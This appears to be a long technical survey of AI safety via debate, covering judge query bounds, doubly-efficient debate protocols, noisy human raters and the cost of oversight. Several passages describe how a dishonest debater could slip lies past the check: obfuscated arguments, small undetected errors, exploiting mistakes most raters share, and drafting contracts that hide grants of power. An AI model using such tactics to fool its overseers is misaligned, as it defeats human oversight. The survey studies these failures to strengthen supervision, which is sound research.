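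In the circuit "(first bit and second bit) or (third bit and fourth bit)", the question 1, 0, 1, 0 makes both "and" gates give 0, so the answer is 0. If Alice wants to claim the answer is 1, she can write 1 for the "or" gate and 0 for both "and" gates, and Bob names the "or" gate. Or she can also write 1 for the first "and" gate, in which case Bob names that gate and the judge reads its inputs, 1 and 0, from the question. In a circuit this small, the judge would do better to read all four bits, but the advantage of debate grows quickly with the circuit's size.

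Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, rounded up if necessary, and the judge then reads three values. The debate query complexity is therefore at most

log₂(circuit size) + 3.

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. If those gates were arranged in 1,024 levels of 1,024, the walk from the top would require the judge to read 1,025 bits. Alice writes over a million bits, but the judge reads at most three of them. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to the judge's total.

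The same method shortens debates about questions in PSPACE. Alice and Bob first play the ordinary game. The judge would normally then substitute all the chosen values into the formula, which takes a polynomial number of steps. Instead, Alice writes out this calculation gate by gate, and Bob names a wrong gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, although it involves no fresh copies. The judge needs only O(log *n*) bits, where *n* is the length of the question, because the logarithm of a polynomial in *n* grows in proportion to log *n*.

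### What O(log *n*) bits can and cannot decide

If the answer can depend on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge must read more than log₂ *n* bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can visit fewer than 2^ℓ different places over all possible debates. Those places must include all *n* bits of the question, so 2^ℓ must exceed *n*. For example, a judge must read at least 21 bits to decide whether 2²⁰ bits contain an odd number of ones. Reading 23 bits is enough, because a circuit with 2²⁰ − 1 gates can compute the answer.

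Together, the upper and lower limits give the paper's main theorem, that the questions with a debate query complexity of O(log *n*) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of polynomial length for each question length. The hint is necessary because the definition allows a different judge for each length. If a judge reads *a* × log₂ *n* bits, a table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do, and this table serves as the hint. Only a polynomial number of places in the debate can matter, and the debaters can leave out the rest by imagining the moves they skip.

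Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that, in practice, the judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit question, however hard the problem is. That figure is close to the lowest possible and too low for many problems. If the judge's final calculation needs *n*³ gates, the bound for a million-bit question is 63 one-bit queries, which is still a tiny part of a debate that may run to many billions of bits.

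Proving that some question needs more than a few bits above log *n* looks very hard. The number of bits needed is at most log₂(circuit size) + 3, so if a question in NP were shown to need log₂ *n* + 6 bits, its smallest circuit would have to contain at least 8*n* gates. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the best proven lower bound for an explicitly described question in NP was about 5*n* gates. Such a proof would therefore be a breakthrough on a problem researchers have struggled with for decades, which is showing that particular problems need large circuits.

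Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces the number of bits it must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a judge, even if it may be wrong a third of the time, must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits. For each bit of the question, they take two questions that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. They construct one debate that fits both questions, in which Alice is honest if the question is the first and Bob is honest if it is the second. A judge who doesn't read the differing bit cannot tell the two cases apart. With fewer than log₂ *n* − 3 queries, the judge misses that bit for at least seven-eighths of the pairs and gets half of those cases wrong, so its error rate is at least 7/16, which is above the one-third allowed.

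In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove that for any question in PSPACE, a judge who tosses O(log *n*) coins can decide with high probability after reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the question is. This is compatible with the result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues because Condon and colleagues count only what the judge reads of the debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count what the judge reads of the question, which is enough on its own to force log *n*.

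In the 1995 protocol, the debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, which spreads each part of a move over a long string so that a few random probes will expose a false move. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later reduced the total length of such debates to little more than the size of the circuit that defines the original debate. These codes suit AI debate poorly because they rely on the algebra that human judgment does not support, and because a single bit of a coded argument would mean nothing to a person.

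*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) weakens the judge in another way, giving it a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, whatever the length of the question. The debaters simulate a machine with several reading heads, each at its own place in the question. Alice reports what every head reads, while the judge secretly follows one head and rejects if Alice misreports what it reads. Repeating this makes the chance of error as small as desired, and the method works for every question in P. It also needs a rule that lets Bob give up a round, because otherwise Alice could tell a lie that the judge missed and then keep the round going forever.

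### Unlimited debaters and real judges

For a circuit of a million gates, the 23-bit protocol requires little computation from the debaters. Both evaluate the circuit, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second, and Bob compares Alice's list with his own. But in the extension to PSPACE, a debater may have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ assignments to play the formula game perfectly with 100 variables. A machine that checked a billion billion assignments every second would need about 40,000 years. Better algorithms solve many formulas much faster, but no known algorithm is fast for all of them.

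This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited the honest side's running time in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. The 2026 paper returns to debaters of unlimited power. It leaves open whether the logarithmic bound still holds when debaters have limited power, and how the bound changes when the judge also has to consult human values.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares several methods of supervising AI by the class of questions each could answer under optimal play. One reader objected in the comments that nobody can build a physical machine that solves every problem in PSPACE, assuming that PSPACE is larger than P. In that case, nobody can build the perfect debaters in the safety argument, so the argument does not cover the systems that people will train. Another reader replied that complexity classes describe how the computation needed grows with the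 size of a problem, while people and machines face fixed limits. A person can solve a small version of a puzzle that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that is easy in theory. On this view, it is still worth knowing that a method would work under optimal play, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best solution given infinite resources.

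The reply justifies using the theorem to rule out bad designs, because there would be little point in training systems for a game that honesty loses even under perfect play. But the reply does not resolve the objection. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters who play almost perfectly would also be almost honest, but admitted they had no solid argument for this.

Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. In the example, 20 of the 23 bits are the number of a gate, which a computer can look up, and the other three require one line of logic, so no person is needed. If the disputed step is whether a contract clause is fair, the verdict is a single bit, but a lawyer might spend an hour on it. The theorem shows that the number of places to check can stay small, but the work at each place depends on how much of the surrounding argument a person must understand to judge it.

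Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Suppose the debaters agree that "the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that she is wrong, because the conclusion follows from the form of the statements. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find the example uncomfortable, and wonder whether people are good at checking sentences whose words they don't understand.

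Irving and colleagues' central caveat was that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. This holds in the formula game because every false claim leaves Bob a winning strategy and the judge never misreads the result. A human judge, however, may reject a sound refutation because it conflicts with an existing belief. Irving and colleagues inferred from the PSPACE theorem that a good enough judge would not limit debate, but they did not know whether people are good enough.

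"AI safety via debate" reports one small experiment with strong debaters and a fallible judge. The judge was a neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the six were bright pixels chosen at random. In the debate version, two programs that could see the whole image each named a digit, one right and one wrong, and took turns revealing bright pixels. The programs examined 10,000 continuations before each move, so they played close to perfectly, and the honest one won for 88.9% of the images. It won for only 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name a digit in advance.

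Most of the successful lies were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was especially easy to present as an 8. The honest program could have refuted this by revealing a dark spot where an 8 would have a bright line, but the rules let it reveal only bright pixels.

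## Doubly-efficient debate when every step can be written down

Perfect play in a debate over 100 variables could take an honest debater thousands of years. In a 2023 paper (presented at ICML in 2024), Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to design debates that a real AI system could win by being honest. Their theorems cover fewer questions than the PSPACE theorem, because they require that someone could write out the whole argument for an answer in steps that people could check one at a time, given enough time. Then the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument takes, and the judge checks a single step.

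### What "doubly-efficient" means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol by three quantities, (*P*, *V*, *q*). *P* is the time each honest debater needs, *V* is the time the judge needs, and *q* is the number of queries the judge makes to the oracle for human judgment. The protocol must also meet the completeness and soundness conditions, which put no limit on the dishonest debater's time. Debate is doubly-efficient if *P* is polynomial in the length of the question, *V* grows at most in proportion to the lengths of the question and of a single query, and *q* grows more slowly than the length of the question, or ideally not at all. It is called "doubly" efficient because both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient.

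Limiting the dishonest debater's computing power as well would make the theorems easier to prove, but the guarantee would then fail if that debater had more computing power than the designers expected.

The definition also requires one honest strategy to work against every opponent, so an honest debater doesn't have to guess how the other side will lie. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. Li and colleagues argue that training is much more stable when honesty is dominant than when the winning strategy depends on what the opponent does.

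Three more numbers describe the task. *T* is the number of steps in the procedure that settles the question. *S* is the amount of memory the procedure uses, which is also the length of a full description of its state at any moment. The length of one query to the oracle is *l*.

Suppose the question is whether a lease of 200 clauses is sound. The procedure checks whether a lawyer would say that two clauses conflict, for every pair, and then whether a tenant would read each clause as intended. That makes 19,900 + 200 = 20,100 questions of human judgment. At five minutes each, they would take a lawyer about 42 forty-hour weeks. *T* includes all these questions plus the copying and bookkeeping between them. *S* must be large enough to hold the lease and a note of how far the procedure has got, while *l* is only the length of two clauses and the question about them.

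### Alice names a middle state

The first protocol uses the same halving as disputes over programs. Alice claims that the procedure accepts this lease. She names middle states and Bob picks the false half, until only two states, one step apart, remain. The judge checks that every state Alice gave is a possible state of the procedure and that the remaining step is correct. If that step requires human judgment, the judge asks a person.

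If the lease is sound, Alice runs the procedure once and keeps a record. Every state she gives is true, so the last step is correct whichever halves Bob picks.

If the lease is not sound, the true run ends by rejecting it, so no correct run leads from the true starting state to the final state that Alice claims. Whatever middle state she names, at least one half must therefore be false. Bob finds it by running the procedure from the start of each half and comparing the results with hers. A false half remains in play after every round, and at the end it is a single false step. Bob computes *T* steps in the first round, *T*/2 in the second and *T*/4 in the third, so his total stays below 2*T*. (The rules printed in the paper send the debate to the half that Bob did not flag. This is a slip, because the proof needs the half that he did.)

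Theorem 5.1 gives the costs as

(O(*T* log *T*), O(*S* log *T*), O(1)).

O(*T* log *T*) means at most some fixed multiple of *T* log *T*, and O(1) means a number that doesn't grow with the task. The honest debaters' running time includes the factor log *T* because a machine simulating the procedure must record its place in memory, which takes about log *T* bits. The judge reads about log₂ *T* states, each of length *S*, and makes at most one query.

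Servers in a dispute over a program send the referee hashes of states, which protect only against liars with realistic computing power. Alice sends the states themselves, so unlimited computing power doesn't help her cheat, but the judge has to read them. If the lease takes a million steps to check, the judge reads about 20 states, each containing the whole lease, which is far more text than the dispute concerns. A computer can do this reading and pass a single question to a lawyer.

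For comparison, the best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes the judge time proportional to *S*² times a power of log *T*. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a single prover could reduce this to *S*. Like the proof of IP = PSPACE, the cited protocol fails when the procedure consults an oracle.

### Alice writes out everything

The second protocol works like the circuit protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2026, with the steps of the procedure in place of gates. Alice writes the whole transcript, including a predicted answer to every question of human judgment, and Bob names one position he says is wrong. The judge checks that one step, reading only what Alice wrote there and the earlier parts it depends on.

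Suppose clause 14 of the lease requires two months' notice and clause 131 requires thirty days. Alice writes that the two clauses do not conflict, and ends her transcript by accepting the lease. Bob points to the line about the two clauses. The judge shows the clauses to a lawyer, who says they conflict, so Alice loses.

Alice could instead admit the conflict on that line and accept the lease anyway. Her false step would then be the move from conflict to acceptance, which the judge could reject without asking a lawyer. As with the gates of a circuit, she can choose where to put the false step but must include one, because a transcript with no false step would match the true run, which rejects the lease.

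Bob can find a false step by carrying out the procedure himself and naming the first position where his transcript differs from Alice's. Everything before that position is correct, so the step there starts from correct information and gets the wrong result. If the lease is sound, Alice's honest transcript contains no false step, and she wins whichever position Bob names.

The proof assumes that the judge looks at the right earlier parts of the transcript, but under the printed rules, Bob tells the judge which parts those are. If he could name the wrong parts without being caught, he could make a correct step look false, so the judge needs some way to check his choice.

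Theorem 5.3 gives the costs as

(O(*T* log *T*), O(*l* log *T*), O(1)).

The judge's time no longer depends on *S*. An ordinary step depends on only a few earlier symbols, and an oracle query depends on at most about *l* of them. The judge also needs up to log *T* bits to locate each symbol.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a debate with cross-examination because they define the term to cover selective reading of the transcript as well as questions to fresh copies. This protocol needs only the selective reading. The copies become useful when human answers vary.

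| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Queries to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited | Polynomial | Up to a polynomial in *T* |
| Middle states (Theorem 5.1) | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Full transcript (Theorem 5.3) | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |

Most of the mathematics was already known, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that these two results are close to classical ones. They add a count of human judgments, kept separate from computation, and show that this count can stay fixed as the task grows. If the lease were ten times as long, the debaters would have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons, but a lawyer would still have to give only one answer.

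That saving depends on Bob. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can handle every computation that consults an oracle.

### Alice proposes the solution

So far, the debaters have argued about an existing lease, but developers would more often want a model to draft one. Theorem 7.1 covers problems whose solutions may be hard to find but could be checked by people, given enough time. This is the class NP with human judgment added.

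Alice first writes a proposed solution, which complexity theorists call a witness. For a legal contract, the witness could be the text together with an explanation of why each passage does what the client wants. The procedure now checks this witness, and the debate continues as before. Alice writes out the whole check, Bob names a step, and the judge examines it. A human rater sees only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

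The proof takes little extra work. If an acceptable contract exists, an honest Alice supplies it and wins by Theorem 5.3. If none exists, anything she writes fails the check, so a transcript that ends in acceptance must contain a false step for Bob to name. The costs are also those of Theorem 5.3. (The statement of Theorem 7.1 gives the debaters' time as O(*T*), but its proof gives O(*T* log *T*).)

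The theorem's bound on the honest debaters' time excludes the time spent finding the solution. Drafting a good contract may take far longer than defending it. If Alice loses, the judge learns only that this contract fails, since a better drafter might have found one that passes.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) illustrates the danger of unchecked drafting with the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. Legislators passed them without realising how much power a few key phrases gave him. In a debate, Moses would face an opponent who knew the law equally well and wanted to expose him.

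But the opponent can win only by showing that a step of the check is wrong. If the check covers only whether each clause is lawful and clear, a lawful, clear clause that is very convenient for Moses will pass. To catch it, someone has to add a question about hidden grants of power to the check. Even then, many different drafts may pass, and Alice chooses among them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can use this kind of freedom to pursue its own aim while defending a correct answer.

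### Human raters during training, none afterwards

Developers start with language models that have already learned a good deal about human judgment from their training text, then train them by having them debate each other. For each lease, Alice fills in 20,100 predicted answers, Bob objects to one, and a real lawyer answers that question. The result determines which debater receives the reward. Each debate requires one human answer, whereas direct supervision would require all 20,100.

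Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not assume the models report their predictions honestly. A dishonest Alice may know what the lawyer would say about clauses 14 and 131 and write the opposite. A real person has to answer the judge's question because the purpose is to train models whose decisions people would agree with.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a type of process-based feedback, which rewards a system for how it reached a result. Alice can lose over a false step even if the lease would never have caused any trouble.

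After training, no person answers questions, and users rely on Alice's output unless Bob objects. The theorem only partly supports this arrangement, because it proves that an efficient honest strategy exists and wins more often than not against any opponent, but not that training will find it.

When Alice is right, Bob loses whether he concedes or objects, whichever line he names, so training him only to win gives him no reason to concede. If he keeps objecting after training, users can never rely on Alice, even when her work is flawless. Developers could reduce the problem by adding a small penalty for failed objections.

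The arrangement also assumes that the debaters stay as honest as they were at the end of training. The later safety argument by Buhl and colleagues instead relies on continuing to train the system while it is in use, to keep its error rate from gradually rising.

### The whole argument must exist

The main limitation Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is that the debating model must be able to produce a complete argument that careful people could have checked in full. Alice has to write out the whole argument even though the judge reads hardly any of it.

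In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. If every step had to be written down, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A human programmer normally explains a function only when a reviewer asks about it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call giving up this flexibility a significant sacrifice.

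The requirement that people can check every step matters most when a model reaches answers by shortcuts. For example, a model might have learned from millions of court decisions to judge well which clauses courts strike down. It could assess a new clause in a moment, but writing out the evidence for its assessment could mean going through much of what it learned from. In their ICML slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the computation needed for honesty as comparable to solving the problem directly. That is true if the model solves the problem by steps that people can check. If it takes a shortcut, *T* is still the length of the checkable version, and arguing honestly may take far more computation than finding the answer did.

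Brown-Cohen uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the objection that some arguments can't be written out in checkable steps. The thesis holds that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Brown-Cohen argues that human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so people could carry out the AI system's computation in their own way, and their version would be at most polynomially longer. The thesis is a conjecture, and many researchers expect quantum computers to violate it, but it is a reasonable assumption about today's AI systems.

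Brown-Cohen then explains that this reply is of little practical help because a polynomial can be enormous. Suppose a model solves a problem in a million steps. If the checkable version takes the square of that number, a computer performing a billion steps per second finishes it in about 17 minutes. If it takes the cube, the same computer needs about 32 years. Brown-Cohen's example is *n*¹⁰⁰, which would expand a shortcut of ten steps to 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The thesis and the theorem still hold, but no one could write out the transcript.

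Even a short translation might not be the right kind of argument. People could check every multiplication inside a neural network and confirm that it outputs "this clause is fair" without learning whether the clause is fair. The theorems require a procedure whose result people would accept as the answer, and a record of the model's arithmetic doesn't provide one.

Alice must write out the full transcript so that Bob can check every step. If she instead wrote a short argument and expanded only the step Bob disputes, the argument could contain steps that neither debater can check, and a dishonest Alice could hide an error where Bob cannot find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

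### The debaters must predict people accurately

Bob can check every step only if he knows what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming AI systems can predict this accurately may attribute too much power to them.

Under this protocol, Alice loses if Bob finds a single wrong answer in her transcript, even one that makes no difference to the result. If she predicts each of the lawyer's answers correctly 99.99% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she gets all 20,100 right only about 13% of the time. To produce a flawless transcript 99% of the time, she would need an error rate of about one in two million answers.

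Bob's mistakes matter too. If neither debater realises that a lawyer would see a conflict between two clauses, Bob doesn't object and the lawyer never sees those clauses. This is especially likely when both debaters are copies of one model, because they will tend to misjudge the same clauses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether debaters with only approximately correct predictions would be enough. Some clauses may not have a single answer to predict, since two competent lawyers can disagree.

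## Doubly-efficient debate when human answers vary

Competent lawyers can disagree about whether two clauses conflict, so Alice can predict the more common answer and still lose because the judge happened to ask a lawyer who disagrees with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a second version of their result, Theorem 6.2, in which the oracle answers yes with some probability. The version of the paper published at ICML describes each query as picking a person at random and asking their opinion. Developers already make this assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences, when they treat each rating as a random draw from the ratings people might give.

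The procedure that settles the question is now random too, so the same lease can pass on one run and fail on the next. It counts as settling the question if it accepts with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when the right answer is no. Some later work, such as that of Li and colleagues, returns to the simpler assumption that each question has one fixed answer.

### How small errors add up

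Alice now has to state what share of people would say yes. A finite number of answers gives only an estimate of that share, so the judge has to accept small errors. In a long procedure, small errors can reverse the result.

Suppose the lease passes only if all 20,100 answers are favourable, and 99.99% of raters would answer favourably on each question. The chance that 20,100 randomly chosen raters all do so is about 13%, so the right answer is that the lease fails. If Alice states 100% every time, she is wrong by only a hundredth of a percentage point on each question, but her figures imply that the lease is certain to pass. To catch her on any one question, the judge would have to ask about 10,000 people to find one who gave an unfavourable answer.

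In general, an error of around 1/*T* in each answer can change the final probability by a large amount over *T* steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the procedure. Compare the real raters with any other imaginable pool of raters. The procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if, on every input,

change in the probability of accepting < *K* × largest change in the share of yes answers to any one question.

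A function is Lipschitz if its output can change at most some fixed number of times as fast as its input. Here all the answers may shift at once, so limiting the effect of each answer alone isn't enough. For the procedures below, *K* is roughly the sum, over all *T* questions, of the chance that the answer to each question decides the result.

| Procedure | Chance that a given answer decides the result | *K* |
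|---|---|---|
| Accept if all *T* answers are yes, when every rater would say yes | 1 | *T* |
| Accept if most answers are yes, when raters are almost evenly split | About 0.8/√*T* | About 0.8√*T* |
| Pick one of the *T* questions at random and follow the answer | 1/*T* | 1 |

A majority vote has a much smaller *K* when opinion is lopsided. If 80% of raters say yes to each question, that share would have to fall by about 30 percentage points to overturn the majority. The probability of accepting can change by at most 1, so *K* is about 1/0.3, or a little over 3, however many questions there are.

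Every procedure with *T* steps satisfies the condition for some *K* of order *T*, but a large *K* makes the debate take more work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that little is lost by leaving out procedures with a large *K*, because a result that tiny errors can overturn means little anyway. They contrast the average of *n* people's answers, which small errors barely affect, with whether the number of yes answers is odd, which changes if a single answer does.

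This defence works for the odd-or-even question but less well for contracts. A contract can fail because of one bad clause, and the misplaced commas that motivate the paper are errors of this kind. The lease check took little work when every question had a fixed answer, but it becomes the worst case in the table once answers vary.

Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can lower *K*. Chen and colleagues suggest this for protocols with a single prover. If the lease procedure asked 101 raters about each point, and at least 90% of them agreed on every point, *K* would fall from as much as 20,100 to below 5. The debaters would then have to predict the answers to about two million questions, and majority voting would still fail on any point where raters are evenly split.

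### One round of the debate

The debate has one round for each step of the procedure:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the transcript is a yes, given the transcript so far. If the step is a question of human judgment, this is the share of raters who would say yes. If it is bookkeeping, the probability is 0 or 1.
2. The debaters jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1. A fresh copy of each debater names a number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers are added, dropping any whole part.
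3. If the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the next bit is a yes. Otherwise it is a no.
4. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to many raters and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure. Bob wins if the two numbers are too far apart, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit of the transcript decides the outcome.

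Suppose Alice has stated 75%, her copy names 0.62 and Bob's names 0.71. The sum is 1.33, so the draw is 0.33, which is below 0.75, and the next bit is a yes. As long as one copy picks its number uniformly at random, the draw is uniformly random whatever the other copy does. This would fail if one side could see the other's number first. If Bob knew Alice's number was 0.62, he could name 0.37 to make the draw 0.99 and force a no.

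The joint draw prevents Alice from choosing the answer. If she made the draw alone, she could state the right probability every time and then pick whichever answer suited her. Each step would look plausible, so Bob would have nothing to object to. Irving and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018 with their noisy weather model.

### Why the honest side wins

The paper sets its tolerances using *d*, which is 150*K* rounded up to a whole number. An honest Alice simulates many raters' answers and states the average, which is almost always within 1/(8*d*) of the true share. An honest Bob makes his own estimate the same way and stops the debate only if Alice's figure differs from it by at least 1/(2*d*). The judge rules against Alice if the raters' answers differ from her figure by at least 1/(4*d*). Bob waits for a larger gap than the judge requires because his estimate and the judge's may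 each be off by up to 1/(8*d*). A gap of 1/(2*d*) by his estimate is then still at least 1/(4*d*) by the judge's.

Alice can tell lies too small for Bob to challenge. But if Bob challenges no step, the debate is equivalent to running the same procedure with a slightly different pool of raters, whose opinions differ from the real raters' by less than 1/*d* on every question. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the probability of accepting by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150.

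Bob sees each draw before he decides whether to object, so a dishonest Bob could stop the debate whenever a draw favours Alice. Stopping doesn't help him, because when Alice's figure is accurate, the judge's sample confirms it with probability above 49/50.

If the right answer is no, the procedure itself accepts with probability at most 1/3. Adding the effect of small lies and the allowances for sampling error gives

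1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

So the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 2/5. A similar calculation shows that the judge accepts a right answer with probability at least 3/5. The honest debater therefore wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates raises this to about 98%.

### What it costs

Theorem 6.2 gives the costs as

(O(*K*²*T* log *T*), O(*K*² + *l* log *T*), O(*K*²)),

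for the honest debaters' time, the judge's time and the number of queries to people.

The number of queries grows with the square of *K* because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and cutting that margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many people. A procedure with a larger *K* magnifies errors more, so the judge has to measure opinion more precisely. Doubling *K* halves the error the judge can allow and quadruples the number of answers needed.

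Without debate, the judge could carry out the whole procedure with at most *T* queries. Debate therefore saves human effort only if *K*² grows more slowly than *T*, or equivalently, if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. A majority vote among evenly split raters is at this limit. If *K* stays fixed while *T* grows, the number of queries needed with debate also stays fixed.

In their ICML slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise the result as needing only O(1) queries to human judgment for any problem a probabilistic algorithm can solve. This informal statement omits the Lipschitz condition and is true only when *K* does not grow with the task.

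### Caffeine and exam results

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The plan is to search the literature, discard any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. The researcher would then combine the results statistically and look for reasons the studies differ.

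Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgment. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and states that 3/4 of raters would find such a flaw in it. Bob stops the debate, and the judge sends the study to raters. If close to 3/4 of them find the flaw, Alice wins. If only 60% do, Bob wins, even though most raters agree with Alice that the study is flawed.

The judge checks Alice's forecast of the raters' opinions and does not have to decide whether the study is flawed. Alice can win even if a quarter of the raters disagree with her. Whether the study stays in the meta-analysis depends on the joint draw. At 75%, a draw of 0.33 removes the study and a draw of 0.81 keeps it.

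Brown-Cohen and colleagues give no value of *K* for this example. *K* would probably be small if dozens of trials pointed clearly in one direction, because modest changes in raters' standards would then rarely change the conclusion. If the pooled effect were close to zero, the conclusion could depend heavily on which trials the raters accepted.

The researcher can also leave the planning to Alice and ask only whether caffeine improves learning. Alice then writes the plan and a justification for each step, and the procedure checks the justification before carrying out the plan. Theorem 7.2 covers this case, with the plan and its justification as the witness. The guarantee and the work required are the same as in Theorem 6.2, again not counting the work of finding a good plan.

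### How large "constant" is

A number of queries that does not grow with the task can still be enormous. If Bob stops the debate, the published protocol has the judge draw 192 × *d*² × log 100 samples. With *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and the number of samples is

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The logarithm is natural because the proof requires the judge's sample to be misleading with probability at most 1/50, and the inequality it uses gives exactly that figure with the natural logarithm. At five minutes per answer, one lawyer working forty-hour weeks would need about 800 years to give 20 million answers, compared with 42 weeks to check the whole lease directly. For the strict lease check with unanimous raters, *K* is 20,100 and the formula requires about 8 quadrillion answers, or a million from every person on Earth.

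These constants were chosen to make the proof work, not to keep the number of samples low. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, reduces the 20 million to about 3.3 million. Also setting *d* to 30*K* instead of 150*K* reduces it to about 130,000, and the honest debater would still win at least 57% of the time. That is still far too many answers for one training label. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves wrote that earlier work on debate had not analysed the practical cost of human oversight.

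The debaters also have to be very precise. With *K* = 1 and the published constants, the judge's tolerance is 1/600, so the judge upholds Alice's claim of 75% when it is challenged only if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of the sampled raters agree. A model has to know the share of people who would say yes to within a fraction of a percentage point, although it no longer has to guess what one particular lawyer will say. Developers could instead poll a few hundred raters and allow a gap of ten points, but the guarantee would then cover only procedures whose results hold despite errors of that size in every answer.

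The ICML version prints the same constants as the 2023 version, and both include a warning that the constants differ in a computer-checked version of the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the checked ones. The checked version, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It proves that the protocol is correct and counts each player's queries to the oracle, but it does not yet cover memory use or other computing time. It also requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

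Irving (2023) announced the formalization and posted its central code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. In the code, the random draw is a fixed part of the protocol instead of something the debaters produce together, so the computer check does not cover the joint draw. That part of the argument is short enough to verify by hand. Bob also has to accept or reject Alice's probability before the draw, whereas in the paper he sees the outcome first.

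The announcement gave both completeness and soundness as 3/5, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether these were marks out of five. Irving replied that they are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. Soundness of 3/5 here means that Bob wins at least 3/5 of the time when he is right, which is equivalent to the paper's limit of 2/5 on the probability of accepting a wrong answer.

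### Disagreement and mistakes

Theorem 6.2 covers disagreement among raters, so the judge can check a debate about a question on which they split 75 to 25. But it treats each answer as an independent draw from the pool, so a transcript can combine standards that no single person would apply together. For example, a strict rater might reject one trial for having too few students, and a lenient rater might then accept another with even fewer.

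The oracle's output also doesn't show why raters split. Half may say yes because the question is a matter of taste, or because nobody knows the answer and everyone is guessing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future models of human judgment should separate randomness due to taste from the judge's lack of knowledge.

Mistakes that most raters share are a harder problem. Suppose a caffeine trial contains a statistical error that only one rater in ten notices. An honest Alice states that 10% of raters would find a flaw, an honest Bob agrees, and the trial usually stays in the meta-analysis. If Bob did object, asking 20 million raters would confirm Alice's figure, because a larger sample measures raters' opinions more precisely but cannot correct a mistake most of them make.

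Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle gets some questions wrong. They ask about errors on a limited number of questions, which could be any of them, and errors on a random set of questions. Their slides also warn that debaters may exploit questions that judges systematically get wrong. When Alice writes the plan herself, she can look for one whose only bad step is a question that most raters answer wrongly.

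## When neither debater can find the false step

Doubly-efficient debate requires a full transcript. When that would be too long to write, Alice could instead use recursive debate, in which she gives a short argument and expands only the step that Bob disputes. This works only if Bob can tell which step to dispute, and a dishonest Alice can sometimes make that impossible.

### Expanding only the disputed step

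*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses recursive debate with two oracles, each of which can answer yes, no or "I don't know". One represents human judgment, as before. The other represents what the AI systems have learned, and both debaters can consult it. Whenever the human oracle answers yes or no, the AI oracle gives the same answer. It can also answer some questions that the human oracle can't, such as whether courts tend to strike down a certain kind of clause.

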